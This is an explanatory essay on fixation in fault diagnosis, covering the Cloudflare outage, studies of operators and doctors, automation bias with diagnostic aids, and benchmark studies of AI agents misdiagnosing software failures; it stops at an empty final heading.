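At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the access permissions on a database. A regular query to that database produced a file listing the traits that the company's bot detector used to tell automated visitors from people. Under the new permissions, the query returned duplicate entries. The file normally contained about 60 traits, and the software that read it could accept no more than 200. The duplicates took the file over the limit, the software failed, and visitors to many websites received error pages. The post-mortem gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start of the trouble.

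The company was updating the database gradually, and the query ran every five minutes. It produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that had been updated. The network therefore failed whenever it received a bad file and recovered whenever it received a good one. Eventually every part of the database was producing bad files, and the recoveries stopped.

This was very unusual for an internal error, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. There had recently been a series of large DDoS attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. Then Cloudflare's status page, where customers check for problems, also went down. Another provider hosted the page, which did not depend on Cloudflare's systems, so some engineers thought an attacker might be targeting both. Cloudflare says the timing was a coincidence.

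The suspicion was reasonable, since an attack would have explained both failures, while a fault inside Cloudflare's network would not have explained why the status page failed. But some evidence favoured an internal fault. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025), based on monitoring from outside the company, reports that the error messages indicated that the servers could be reached but were failing to process requests. That did not rule out an attack, because a flood of traffic can also overload servers.

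Engineers could easily have mistaken a chance recovery for evidence that a remedy had worked, though Cloudflare does not report that anyone did. In the first hour and a half, they were trying measures such as limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. If half the files were good, a useless action taken during a failure would have had about a 50% chance of being followed by a recovery at the next update, and a 75% chance within two.

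At 13:05, the operators switched two affected services to an older version of the software that handled web requests, and the errors decreased. They could have wrongly concluded from this that the newer version was to blame, but both versions were reading the bad file. The older one did not crash, but it scored every visitor as a likely bot, so some websites would have turned away real people.

By 13:37, the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. They stopped producing new copies at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier version, which restored most traffic. Cloudflare does not say how long they suspected an attack, so it is unclear how much of the delay the false lead caused. In this case, asking the usual question about recent changes could have led them to the cause, because the company had changed the permissions less than half an hour before the first errors.

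## Why operators keep a wrong explanation

Cloudflare's engineers eventually dropped the idea of an attack. Other operators keep a wrong explanation even though the symptom persists and no new evidence supports it. Psychologists have described how people with this fixation behave, but they are less sure what causes it.

### What fixation looks like

Woods and colleagues summarise three patterns of behaviour that De Keyser and Woods (1990) identified in fixated operators. Each is named for what the operator seems to be thinking.

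In "everything but that", the operator considers many explanations but never the right one. The behaviour looks incoherent from outside because the operator jumps from one action to another and none of them works. When the leaking tank's level falls, the operator might replace the level sensor, restart the controller and clean the inlet valve without ever looking for a leak.

An operator showing "this and nothing else" sticks to one strategy and may repeat an action or recheck a reading many times. At the tank, this operator would keep commanding the inlet valve to open when it was already fully open. The repetition makes the pattern easy to spot. Operators often notice that their approach isn't working but still don't change it.

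In the pattern called "everything is OK", the operator does not react to signs of trouble, or explains each one away. William Zewe did something like this at Three Mile Island when he attributed the heat in the discharge pipe to a valve that had always leaked a little.

Fixated operators can also be hard to help. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa note in *Is Overcoming of Fixation Possible?* (2002) that the operators observed by De Keyser and Woods rejected advice and ignored low-level alarms.

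### Garden-path problems

Fixation is more likely in garden-path problems, where strong early cues favour a wrong answer and the cues for the right one come later and are usually weaker. The term comes from Johnson, Moen and Thompson (1988), who argued that people fail on such problems because they use a method that works most of the time. On this view, the operator neither lacks knowledge nor reasons unusually badly.

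These problems are hard because even an operator who weighs every cue correctly can still favour the wrong explanation after two pieces of contrary evidence. Suppose two explanations start out equally likely, and the first cue is 20 times more likely under the wrong one. The wrong explanation then has a probability of 95%. If each later cue is independent of the others and three times more likely under the right explanation, that probability falls to 87% after one such cue, 69% after two and 43% after three.

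An operator who considers the later cues one at a time may never abandon a wrong explanation. Any single cue lowers the operator's confidence in it only from 95% to 87%, so the operator can reasonably dismiss that cue as a fluke. The mistake is to judge the next cue starting from 95% again instead of 87%.

The setting can be the strong early cue. In *The effect of an electronic cognitive aid on the management of ST-elevation myocardial infarction during caesarean section* (2017), teams treated a simulated patient who had a heart attack while giving birth. The researchers supplied as many clear cues as they could, but two teams settled on amniotic fluid embolism, an emergency specific to childbirth. The researchers consider the error in such cases to be the failure to check the first diagnosis, not the diagnosis itself.

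### Attention that does not shift

Woods and colleagues suggest four processes that may produce fixation. The operator may not shift attention, may not recall relevant knowledge, may think of too few alternative explanations, or may prefer a single cause to several. The evidence for these processes varies considerably.

Researchers usually test attention by introducing a second fault while a person is still working on the first. They call a delayed response to the second fault "cognitive lock-up". Moray and Rotenberg (1989) reported it in an early study of simulated process control, where they recorded both eye movements and control actions. With both records, a researcher can distinguish an operator who never looks at the second fault from one who looks but doesn't act.

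*The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (1996) describes a similar experiment with a simulated ship. Participants supervised four independent subsystems and had to diagnose any deviation before they could correct it. They could have gained time for the diagnosis by stabilising a new fault first. Most tended to finish the search they had begun and neglected to monitor the other subsystems meanwhile, although individuals differed widely. In *Fault management in supervisory control* (2000), 39 students on maritime courses also dealt with disturbances one after another, even when a fault in one part of the ship was spreading to others.

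*Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* (2016), by Meike Jipp of the German Aerospace Center, examined why some people get stuck on one failure more than others do. Jipp asked 85 participants to monitor automated aircraft functions and measured how quickly they reacted to failures. They reacted more slowly when a failure followed another than when it came first. Participants with better working memory and sustained attention reacted slightly faster to the first failure, and their advantage was larger on the next one.

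According to the publisher's press release, *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators*, the participants were students, and the autopilot failed before the engine did. If every participant had the failures in that order, some of the delay may have occurred because the engine failure was harder to notice.

Workload seems to matter too. In *The effect of task load on the occurrence of cognitive lockup* (2011), 16 pilots flew a realistic simulator while researchers timed how long they took to start a new, high-priority task. The results suggested that time pressure and having more tasks made lockup more likely. The researchers cautioned that lockup is rarely observable, which limits any experiment on it.

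These studies are good evidence that people are slow to switch from one problem to another. They are weaker evidence that people keep wrong explanations, because a participant who ignored the second fault may have understood the first correctly. Lock-up can explain why operators miss a cue that contradicts their explanation, but not why they see the cue and dismiss it, as Zewe did.

Van der Vlugt and Wieringa also doubt that limited mental capacity fully explains fixation, because people sometimes fixate in simple situations. They suggest instead that fixated people do not realise what effect their own behaviour is having, an idea they took from a theory of human communication and did not test.

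### Knowledge that stays unused

An operator may know a fact that would settle the diagnosis but never think of it. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) ran a relevant randomised trial, *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, although it mainly studied how hearing a wrong diagnosis before seeing the patient affects a doctor.

The trial used a computer-controlled mannequin to simulate a patient having a heart attack, and an experienced physician spoke the patient's part. When a participant asked the patient why he had come, he said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath. In one version, the doctor had called it a medical emergency. In another, the doctor had correctly suspected a heart attack, and in a third, the doctor had wrongly suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The patient's other answers followed the same script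 in every version.

The researchers randomly assigned 156 medical students to the three versions. They then assigned 44 physicians to either the neutral version or the one with the wrong diagnosis. Participants had four minutes to assess the patient, or five if they had heard the wrong diagnosis.

| What the family doctor had suspected | Students who identified the heart attack | Physicians who identified the heart attack |
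|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis given | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | Not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

Of those who had heard the wrong diagnosis, 60% of the students and 26% of the physicians gave it as their own. The scoring was lenient, since mentioning a heart attack as a possibility counted as correct. The figures for physicians are less certain than those for students. Meyer and colleagues planned to recruit about 80 physicians but stopped at 44 because the difference had passed a preset limit. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to overstate effects.

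Participants had good reason to take the family doctor's opinion seriously, but they were wrong to hardly test it. Students given the wrong diagnosis typically asked one question about the symptoms or risk factors of an embolism, and physicians asked three. The students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to identify the heart attack.

Before the simulation, the students had listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack. Among those given the wrong diagnosis, listing the quality and spread of the pain had almost no correlation with asking about them (−0.01 and 0.09). This suggests that they had the knowledge but did not use it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the correlations would also be near zero if nearly all of them had listed both symptoms.

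The physicians' treatment also followed their diagnosis. Only 21% of those given the wrong diagnosis administered nitroglycerine, a common treatment for heart-related chest pain, compared with 76% of the others. But 91% either identified the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a routine recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have revealed it even if the physician had been given the wrong diagnosis.

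### Too few alternatives

A study by Jenny Rudolph only partly supports the idea that people who consider more explanations do better than those who fixate on too few. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports the results.

Rudolph observed 39 advanced trainee anaesthetists in a simulated operating room. Each took over a 29-year-old patient who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her oxygen level began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube. An asthma attack or a collapsed lung seemed plausible, but some of the evidence contradicted every explanation except the blocked tube. Rudolph sorted the doctors into four groups by how they tackled the problem. The table gives the average for each group.

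| Approach | Doctors | Diagnoses considered | Times the favourite diagnosis came up | Different steps taken to treat or test a diagnosis | Doctors who solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The adaptive doctors stood out for working through more of the standard steps for a diagnosis, which produced new evidence that let them rule diagnoses out. They also considered more diagnoses than the fixated doctors. But the "vagabonding" doctors, who moved from one diagnosis to another without testing any thoroughly, considered the most, and none of them solved the problem.

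Rudolph grouped the doctors by their behaviour, so the differences in behaviour between the groups result partly from how she defined them. We cannot conclude from the figures that a fixated doctor would have succeeded by taking more steps, though this seems likely when some of those steps would have exposed the blockage.

The fixated doctors also received evidence against their diagnosis. An earlier version of the paper, *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (2007), describes how they came to interpret the results of their actions as support for the diagnosis. Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of this process, in which a doctor gives less weight to new cues as the favoured diagnosis comes to seem more plausible. If the operator in the garden-path example gave contrary cues less weight, treating each as 1.7 times more likely under the right explanation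 instead of three times, it would take six cues rather than three to overturn the wrong one. The model shows that this process could produce fixation, but it is not separate evidence that it did, because the researchers built the model to reproduce Rudolph's findings.

Rudolph's *Into the big muddy and out again* attributes the failures to weaknesses in the doctors' reflection, communication and ability to monitor their own thinking. A lack of technical knowledge does not seem to have been the main problem, since doctors learn about blocked tubes in training.

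### A handover that made no measurable difference

Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan (2025), in *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency*, used almost the same emergency to test whether a misleading handover delays the diagnosis. Their participants were 34 doctors in South Africa who had recently passed an anaesthesia examination. They randomly assigned 17 to read a written handover that described the patient as previously healthy, and 17 to read one that described the patient as having poorly controlled asthma. A mucus plug then blocked the breathing tube. The researchers expected the mention of asthma to steer doctors towards diagnosing bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways.

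The median time to the correct diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups, which was also the longest time possible. Timing started when the patient's oxygen began to fall, two minutes into the scenario, and the scenario lasted at most six minutes. Presumably at least half of each group had not found the answer by the end. Because both medians were at the limit, they cannot reveal a difference between the groups.

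Other results were also inconclusive. Twelve of the 17 doctors given the neutral handover considered the correct diagnosis at some point, compared with nine of the 17 given the asthma handover. With groups this small, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-percentage-point advantage for the asthma handover to a 50-point disadvantage.

Even so, examiners saw doctors in both groups fixate on a single diagnosis, and afterwards eight doctors in the neutral group and nine in the asthma group named bronchospasm as their leading diagnosis. The patient's high airway pressure and silent chest were apparently enough to create a garden path by suggesting this wrong diagnosis, even without a misleading handover. Removing the tube would have saved the patient, but only 13 of the 34 doctors did so.

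This may explain why the wrong suggestion had a much larger effect in the trial by Meyer and colleagues. Their participants nearly always found the heart attack when nobody misled them, so a false lead could greatly reduce their accuracy. The suggestion was also stronger because it named a diagnosis, whereas the handover in South Africa only mentioned an existing illness.

### One cause or several

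An operator who has found one cause may see no need for another. Hagmayer and Waldmann's students behaved this way in the pirate game. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017), a pilot study, lists "search satisfying", or stopping a search once it has found something, among the most frequent errors.

Preferring a single fault is often sensible. If two independent faults are each present 1% of the time, both will be present only once in 10,000 times, so a single fault that explains all the symptoms is much more likely. But operators know that their own actions happened, so an explanation that combines one of those actions with a 1% fault has a probability of 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. The nuclear crews knew they were cooling the plant, so they needed only one unlikely event, a leaking valve, to complete their explanation.

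It is hard to say whether operators should look for one cause or several. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack partly because an attack would have explained two failures that turned out to be unrelated. But crew E in the nuclear study missed the leak because, unlike crew M, it did not see that one fault could explain everything.

### From medicine to the control room

The medical trials give clearer figures than most control-room studies, but the figures probably do not transfer to control rooms. The trials tested the reasoning of individual doctors, and Meyer and colleagues told the nurse in the room not to interfere with the assessment. NRC's *Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016) emphasises that nuclear plants are run by highly trained, supervised crews guided by procedures. With a colleague or a written procedure to check against, an operator may catch an error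 that a doctor working alone would miss. The doctors also had only minutes, whereas the valve at Three Mile Island was open for more than two hours.

Experience may reduce the effect too. In the heart attack trial, the wrong diagnosis lowered the success rate by 65 percentage points among students but by 30 among physicians.

An early label probably does change which information people look for in control rooms too. Such labels can come from shift handovers, the wording of alarms or the titles of emergency procedures. A doctor often has to ask a question or order a test to get a cue, while a control room already displays hundreds of readings, but an operator still has to look at the right one. In the nuclear study, crew H gave no sign of having checked the water level in the reactor vessel, although the reading was displayed.

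### Is fixation only hindsight?

A sceptic could say that "fixation" is just a name for having been wrong for a long time. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa point out that the same behaviour can be good practice or fixation depending on what the observer knows. For example, an operator who does nothing while the plant is healthy is doing the job properly. Crew 11 in the nuclear study held to the same explanation as six other crews, but it looks fixated mainly because its valve really was leaking.

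Boitor, Surcel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* that hindsight can lead experts reviewing an accident to blame a clinician's narrowed attention without properly considering other causes. They want experts to separate what the clinician could have known at the time from what emerged later.

The usual reply is that the definition of fixation also requires persistence and opportunities to revise. An observer can check for persistence without knowing the correct diagnosis, for example by counting how often an operator repeats an action that isn't working. Opportunities are harder to judge because somebody has to decide which cue should have changed the operator's mind, and hindsight can distort that decision.

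A control group can show whether the available information was sufficient for a correct diagnosis, without relying on a reviewer's opinion. In the heart attack trial it was sufficient, because 95% of the physicians who had heard no diagnosis found the right one, with the same patient and a minute less to do it. In the blocked-tube trial, only seven of the 17 doctors with the neutral handover removed the tube, so the cues may have been too weak. If so, "fixation" would be an unfair description of the doctors who failed. Accident investigators have no control group, and rerunning the events in a simulator, as KNKT did after the Sriwijaya crash, is only a partial substitute.

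The reply justifies using "fixation" to describe a crew's behavior, but not to explain it. Saying that a crew kept its diagnosis because it was fixated only repeats that the crew kept it.

### Chasing every signal

An operator can also revise an explanation too readily. In Rudolph's study, the 17 vagabonding doctors did no better than the 11 fixated ones. Woods and colleagues describe a conflict between updating an explanation and keeping it coherent. An operator who attends to every new signal may never form a complete picture. In the maritime experiment with 39 students, participants took longer to solve problems when there were false alarms.

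Some stubbornness may therefore be useful. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), the published version of the paper on Rudolph's doctors, argues that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, can help people solve problems. A doctor who drops a diagnosis at the first contrary sign doesn't keep it long enough to test it.

How readily an operator should check odd readings depends on how many come from real faults and how long each check takes. Suppose one odd reading in 50 comes from a real fault. If each check takes five minutes, an operator who checks them all will spend a little over four hours for every fault found, which is impossible in an emergency. If each check takes ten seconds, that falls to about eight minutes.

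## When an automated aid supplies the diagnosis

Many control systems now include an aid that reads the same instruments as the operator and displays a diagnosis. The aid can save a lot of time, and the operator usually still decides whether to act on the diagnosis. But the operator's task changes from finding a cause to checking the one displayed.

### Checking a diagnosis

Checking a diagnosis is usually quicker than searching for one, but it is easy to do badly. Suppose the water tank has a diagnostic aid. The operator raises the outflow to 12 L/s, the level begins to fall, and the aid displays "inlet valve stuck". The operator sees that the level is falling and accepts the diagnosis. But a leak would also make the level fall, so this check could not have exposed a mistake. Checking the inflow meter could have, because it would read 10 L/s with a stuck valve and 12 L/s with a leak.

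Psychologists use the term automation bias when an operator follows an aid's output without enough checking or misses something the aid fails to report. The operator may act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or do nothing because the aid gave no warning, which is an error of omission. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) use automation bias more narrowly, linking it with wrong advice, and they link missing advice with complacency.

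A wrong diagnosis from an automated aid is like the family doctor's wrong suggestion in the heart attack trial, except that the operator has often already seen the aid be right many times.

### The life-support experiments

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested such an aid on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults could occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen equipment. They included blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors.

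When something failed, a master alarm came on. Participants had to identify the fault, order the right repair from a menu and control the affected equipment by hand during the 60-second repair. If they ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs were hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the researchers could record which readings a participant had opened. Two to four readings were enough to confirm or reject most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the participant also had to change a setting and see how the system responded.

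The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second group's aid displayed a diagnosis, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. All the students learned to diagnose the faults by hand. The researchers told those with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

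The students in the three groups that received an aid identified about 84% of faults correctly before they had it and nearly 100% with it. Students without an aid reached about 91% over the same period. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

| Group | Students who got this fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
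| Diagnosis, list and automatic execution | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids were small enough to be due to chance. Overall, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, although nearly everyone without an aid could identify the fault.

The students could reasonably expect the aid to be right. After 18 correct diagnoses, a simple rule for estimating probability from an unbroken run of successes gives a 95% chance that the next will be correct. But a reading that is 20 times more likely if the aid is wrong than if it is right would reduce that chance to 49%. The readings in this experiment clearly contradicted the aid, and the students erred by not revising their expectation.

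If every fault counts equally, the aid still did more good than harm in the experiment. At these rates, it would have to be wrong about one time in five before students with the aid identified fewer faults than those without it. This threshold is probably too low, because people become more careful after they have seen an aid fail. But it doesn't account for the possibility that one wrong repair does more damage than several slow ones.

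Manzey and colleagues also took the aids away for the last 40 minutes. The students had not become worse at diagnosis, but those whose aid had carried out the actions were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start. The other two groups with aids had improved at this.

### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's mistaken diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the mistake. The other seven did not check the diagnosis.

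Students who caught the aid's mistake looked at each reading for longer than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to find out what such people had noticed. They gave 88 students the most automated aid, stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis.

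| What the student had done | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Left out at least one necessary check | 6 |
| Made every check but could not correctly report what the readings showed | 4 |
| Made every check, correctly reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

Manzey and colleagues call the middle group's error "looking-but-not-seeing" and attribute it to a loss of attention, in which people keep opening the readings out of habit but stop taking them in. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

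Inattention may not be the whole explanation. Three of the four students in the middle group remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what the aid's diagnosis implied, but the flow had been far too low. They may have paid no attention to the number and later remembered what they expected, or their expectation may have affected how they read it. Four people are too few to tell which.

Only one student clearly discounted evidence they had understood. Most had either not collected the evidence or not taken it in, which suggests that telling operators to give more weight to contrary evidence would not help most of them.

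These errors also differ from fixation. Students with an aid typically ordered a repair within half a minute of the alarm, so they had little time to persist in a wrong explanation. If they ordered the wrong repair, the red light soon gave them a reason to reconsider. Operators get no such prompt when the symptom happens to fade after the wrong action, as it did at Kegworth.

### Experience of an aid's failures

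The second experiment also tested whether having seen the aid fail makes people more careful. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Students who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings during normal operation, while the others opened 92%. The students who saw the early failure regained their trust in the aid after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still kept checking.

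Experience of a different type of failure does not seem to help in the same way. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience an aid that failed to report faults, and only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the failures later made fewer errors of omission, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, which three quarters of all participants did.

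A 2016 experiment compared the two types of failure. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process. The automatic fault-repair system always worked for some of them, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for others, and sometimes missed faults for the rest. A week later, everyone spent three hours with a system that failed in both ways.

Participants made far more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Those who had trained with a system that missed faults were especially likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to watch for faults when the system reported none, but had no reason to doubt the diagnoses it gave. The training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test, so trust alone is unlikely to explain the errors.

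The students in these experiments could compare the aid's diagnosis with readings that had a definite meaning, whereas a radiologist has to compare it with their own judgement of an image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 images, which may be more often than a hospital would accept from a real system.

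*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The later result with the early failure suggests that experiencing a relevant failure can make the bias much less common. This does not quite contradict the review, since two of the 44 students still followed the wrong diagnosis.

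### AI agents as diagnosticians

The aids in those experiments chose from a short list of faults. Companies now use AI agents for much more open-ended diagnosis, particularly of failures in large software systems. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps by calling software tools. The software that runs those tools and passes their results back to the model is called a harness.

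*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 90 realistic failures for testing such agents. The name comes from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Each test starts a working application, such as a social network or a ticket shop, that is made of many small services and has simulated users. The researchers then introduce a fault, such as a wrong network port, a missing setting or a disk that returns errors.

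The agent can read the system's measurements and logs, trace individual requests and run commands. It must submit a written diagnosis before trying to repair the fault. Another AI model marks the diagnosis against the true cause using nine yes-or-no criteria, and the agent must meet at least seven. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time. A separate program checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

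Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each problem. They repeated the tests with "noise", meaning brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault. Across these conditions, the agents correctly diagnosed between 38% and 73% of the failures and repaired between 40% and 79%. Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had the highest diagnosis rate, 73%, which fell to 63% with noise. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so current agents probably do better.

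The agents did worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier tests had not included. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 38% of these correctly. In one problem, a faulty disk made databases crash with an input/output error. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy use or poor error handling in the application. Tools for inspecting the disk were available, but none of the agents suggested using them.

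In some other problems, a temporary overload and a permanent restriction together left the application stuck in a slow state. The agents usually found a fault in the application's settings but missed the restriction on its resources, which produced no error messages. In one run, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found the restriction but dismissed the other fault as a consequence of it, settling for one cause when there were two, as the students in the pirate game had.

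### How the agents go wrong

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, looked more closely at the steps that lead agents to wrong diagnoses. They ran nine harnesses, one of them with two different models, on 500 simulated incidents in a railway ticketing application, producing 5,000 records. The agents only had to name the faulty service and could not attempt a repair. They named it correctly in 43% to 90% of incidents, depending on the harness and model, and Sonnet 4.6 in a general research harness scored highest.

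Even the successful agents rarely had a complete explanation. Lu and colleagues also scored how well each agent traced the fault's spread from one service to the next. No combination averaged more than 0.67 out of 1, even in the runs where it had named the right service.

The researchers then examined all 154 failed runs of the research harness, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen 3.5 Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They sorted the errors into three groups. In the first, the agent never collected some important evidence. In the second, it collected the evidence but misread it. In the third, its reasoning was not properly based on the evidence. The table lists some of the most common errors, and a run could contain several.

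| Family | Error | Failed Sonnet runs | Failed Qwen runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not collected | Did not test the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% |
| Evidence not collected | Did not compare readings with those from before the incident | 26% | 52% |
| Evidence misread | Misunderstood which side of a connection a reading described | 86% | 62% |
| Evidence misread | Took missing or flat data as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
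| Reasoning not tied to evidence | Kept an early hypothesis despite later conflicting evidence | 28% | 35% |
| Reasoning not tied to evidence | Reported a type of fault that was not among the permitted answers | 82% | 20% |

These families of errors partly match those of the life-support students, who left out a check, failed to take in a reading or, in one case, overrode what they had seen. The agents misread evidence more often than they held on to an early hypothesis, and most of the students' errors likewise came before they weighed any evidence.

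One incident on a different test system shows how several errors can combine. The researchers had slowed a disk on a storage node, and the only visible effect was that some requests elsewhere took much longer than usual. The agent blamed the advertising service and never examined the storage equipment. The advertising service produced anomalies all the time, so seeing them during the incident was almost no evidence that it was the cause. Comparing the service's behavior before and during the incident would have shown this. The pilots at Schiphol had a similar problem with idle thrust, which they would have seen whether or not there was a fault.

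### DiagGuard

Lu and colleagues used their list of errors to design DiagGuard, an addition to the harness. One part, the Grounder, gives the agent a summary of what data exist before its first query, so that it is less likely to overlook a whole class of equipment. The other part, the Verifier, prompts the agent to check its approach before it starts and to reconcile its answer with the evidence before it submits. DiagGuard has no access to the correct answer. In the storage incident, the agent with DiagGuard went on to examine the storage equipment and found the faulty node.

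The researchers tested DiagGuard on two sets of incidents they had not used to design it. It improved accuracy in all 14 combinations of harness, model and incident set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for a harness that originally got only 3.5% right, so that gain is weak evidence of how much a good agent would improve.

A test on 400 incidents, which the researchers repeated five times, gives a better idea of how each part contributes.

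| Version | Correct diagnoses | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| With the Verifier | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| With the Grounder | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| With both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

Extra computing alone probably does not explain the gain, because the version that used the most computing improved the least. Still, the full version was wrong almost half the time. On the other incident set, agents abandoned a source of evidence after a failed query in 5% of runs with DiagGuard, down from 15% without it. DiagGuard did not significantly reduce how often agents misread connections between services. Prompting an agent to collect evidence seems easier than getting it to interpret that evidence correctly.

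### Is "fixation" a fair word?

Some of the agents' errors closely resemble fixation. In one SREGym problem, a service kept crashing because its database had an invalid password. The agents often blamed a memory shortage, although they had seen that the basic network connection worked and only the database login failed. In one run, the agent mentioned the password setting several times as a possible cause but still submitted the memory explanation.

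Clark and colleagues consider this part of a wider pattern in which agents treat the first plausible anomaly as the answer. But many of those cases do not meet the definition of fixation. In another problem, for example, one of the application's services lacked a setting, and neither Stratus, a harness built for this kind of work, nor Claude Code inspected that service in any run. They stopped searching too early, so they had no contrary evidence to dismiss.

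Agents also revise their explanations when a repair fails. Without noise, Stratus running Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. With noise, the difference almost disappeared, partly because the agent often ran out of time.

Sometimes the harness prevents an agent from revising its hypotheses. One design in the study by Lu and colleagues set its hypotheses at the start and allowed only three steps for retrieving evidence. After those steps, the agent could not collect more evidence and so had no opportunity to revise its hypotheses. They also found that error patterns were more similar between two models in the same harness than between different harnesses.

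The strongest evidence on this question comes from *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven AI models on simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 invented genes connected in a hidden network, and one gene or external signal was faulty. The models could raise, lower or block the activity of any gene and observe the effect. They then had to name the fault and restore the organism to health.

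Because the researchers had built the networks, they could calculate what every possible fault would have produced in every experiment. The available experiments were enough to identify the fault in 53 of the 60 organisms. Where rival explanations could be told apart, the models ran at least one experiment that did so in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions, although they typically ran another 16 experiments after first obtaining the decisive evidence.

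An accident investigator would probably call this fixation, since the evidence was available and the model persisted. Gogleva and colleagues tested that interpretation by giving the models the record of a real session with different amounts of help. The models chose the right one of two rival explanations 88% to 100% of the time when the record included the result each explanation predicted, but 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. They also usually abandoned a hypothesis once its conflict with the evidence was explicit.

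The models therefore mostly failed to recognise that a result contradicted their explanation. By the standard Woods and colleagues use, people who cannot interpret a cue are not fixated on their explanation. The models also made the opposite error, wrongly changing their hypothesis in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases where the result could not distinguish between two explanations.

Other research gives a larger role to anchoring, which means committing too early to one idea. Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ran 48,000 simulated software failures with six openly available models and identified 16 common types of reasoning failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, cites controlled tests in which anchoring and failing to revise were among the strongest predictors of a wrong diagnosis. These behaviors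 may not cause the wrong diagnoses, however, because a difficult incident could make an agent both more likely to cling to a poor idea and more likely to be wrong for other reasons.

"Fixation" fairly describes the password case and perhaps the one-third of failed runs in which Lu and colleagues saw an agent keep an early hypothesis despite the evidence against it. The word is misleading as a general name for these agents' errors, because it suggests that they understood the contrary evidence and resisted it.

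### What a successful repair tells a human checker

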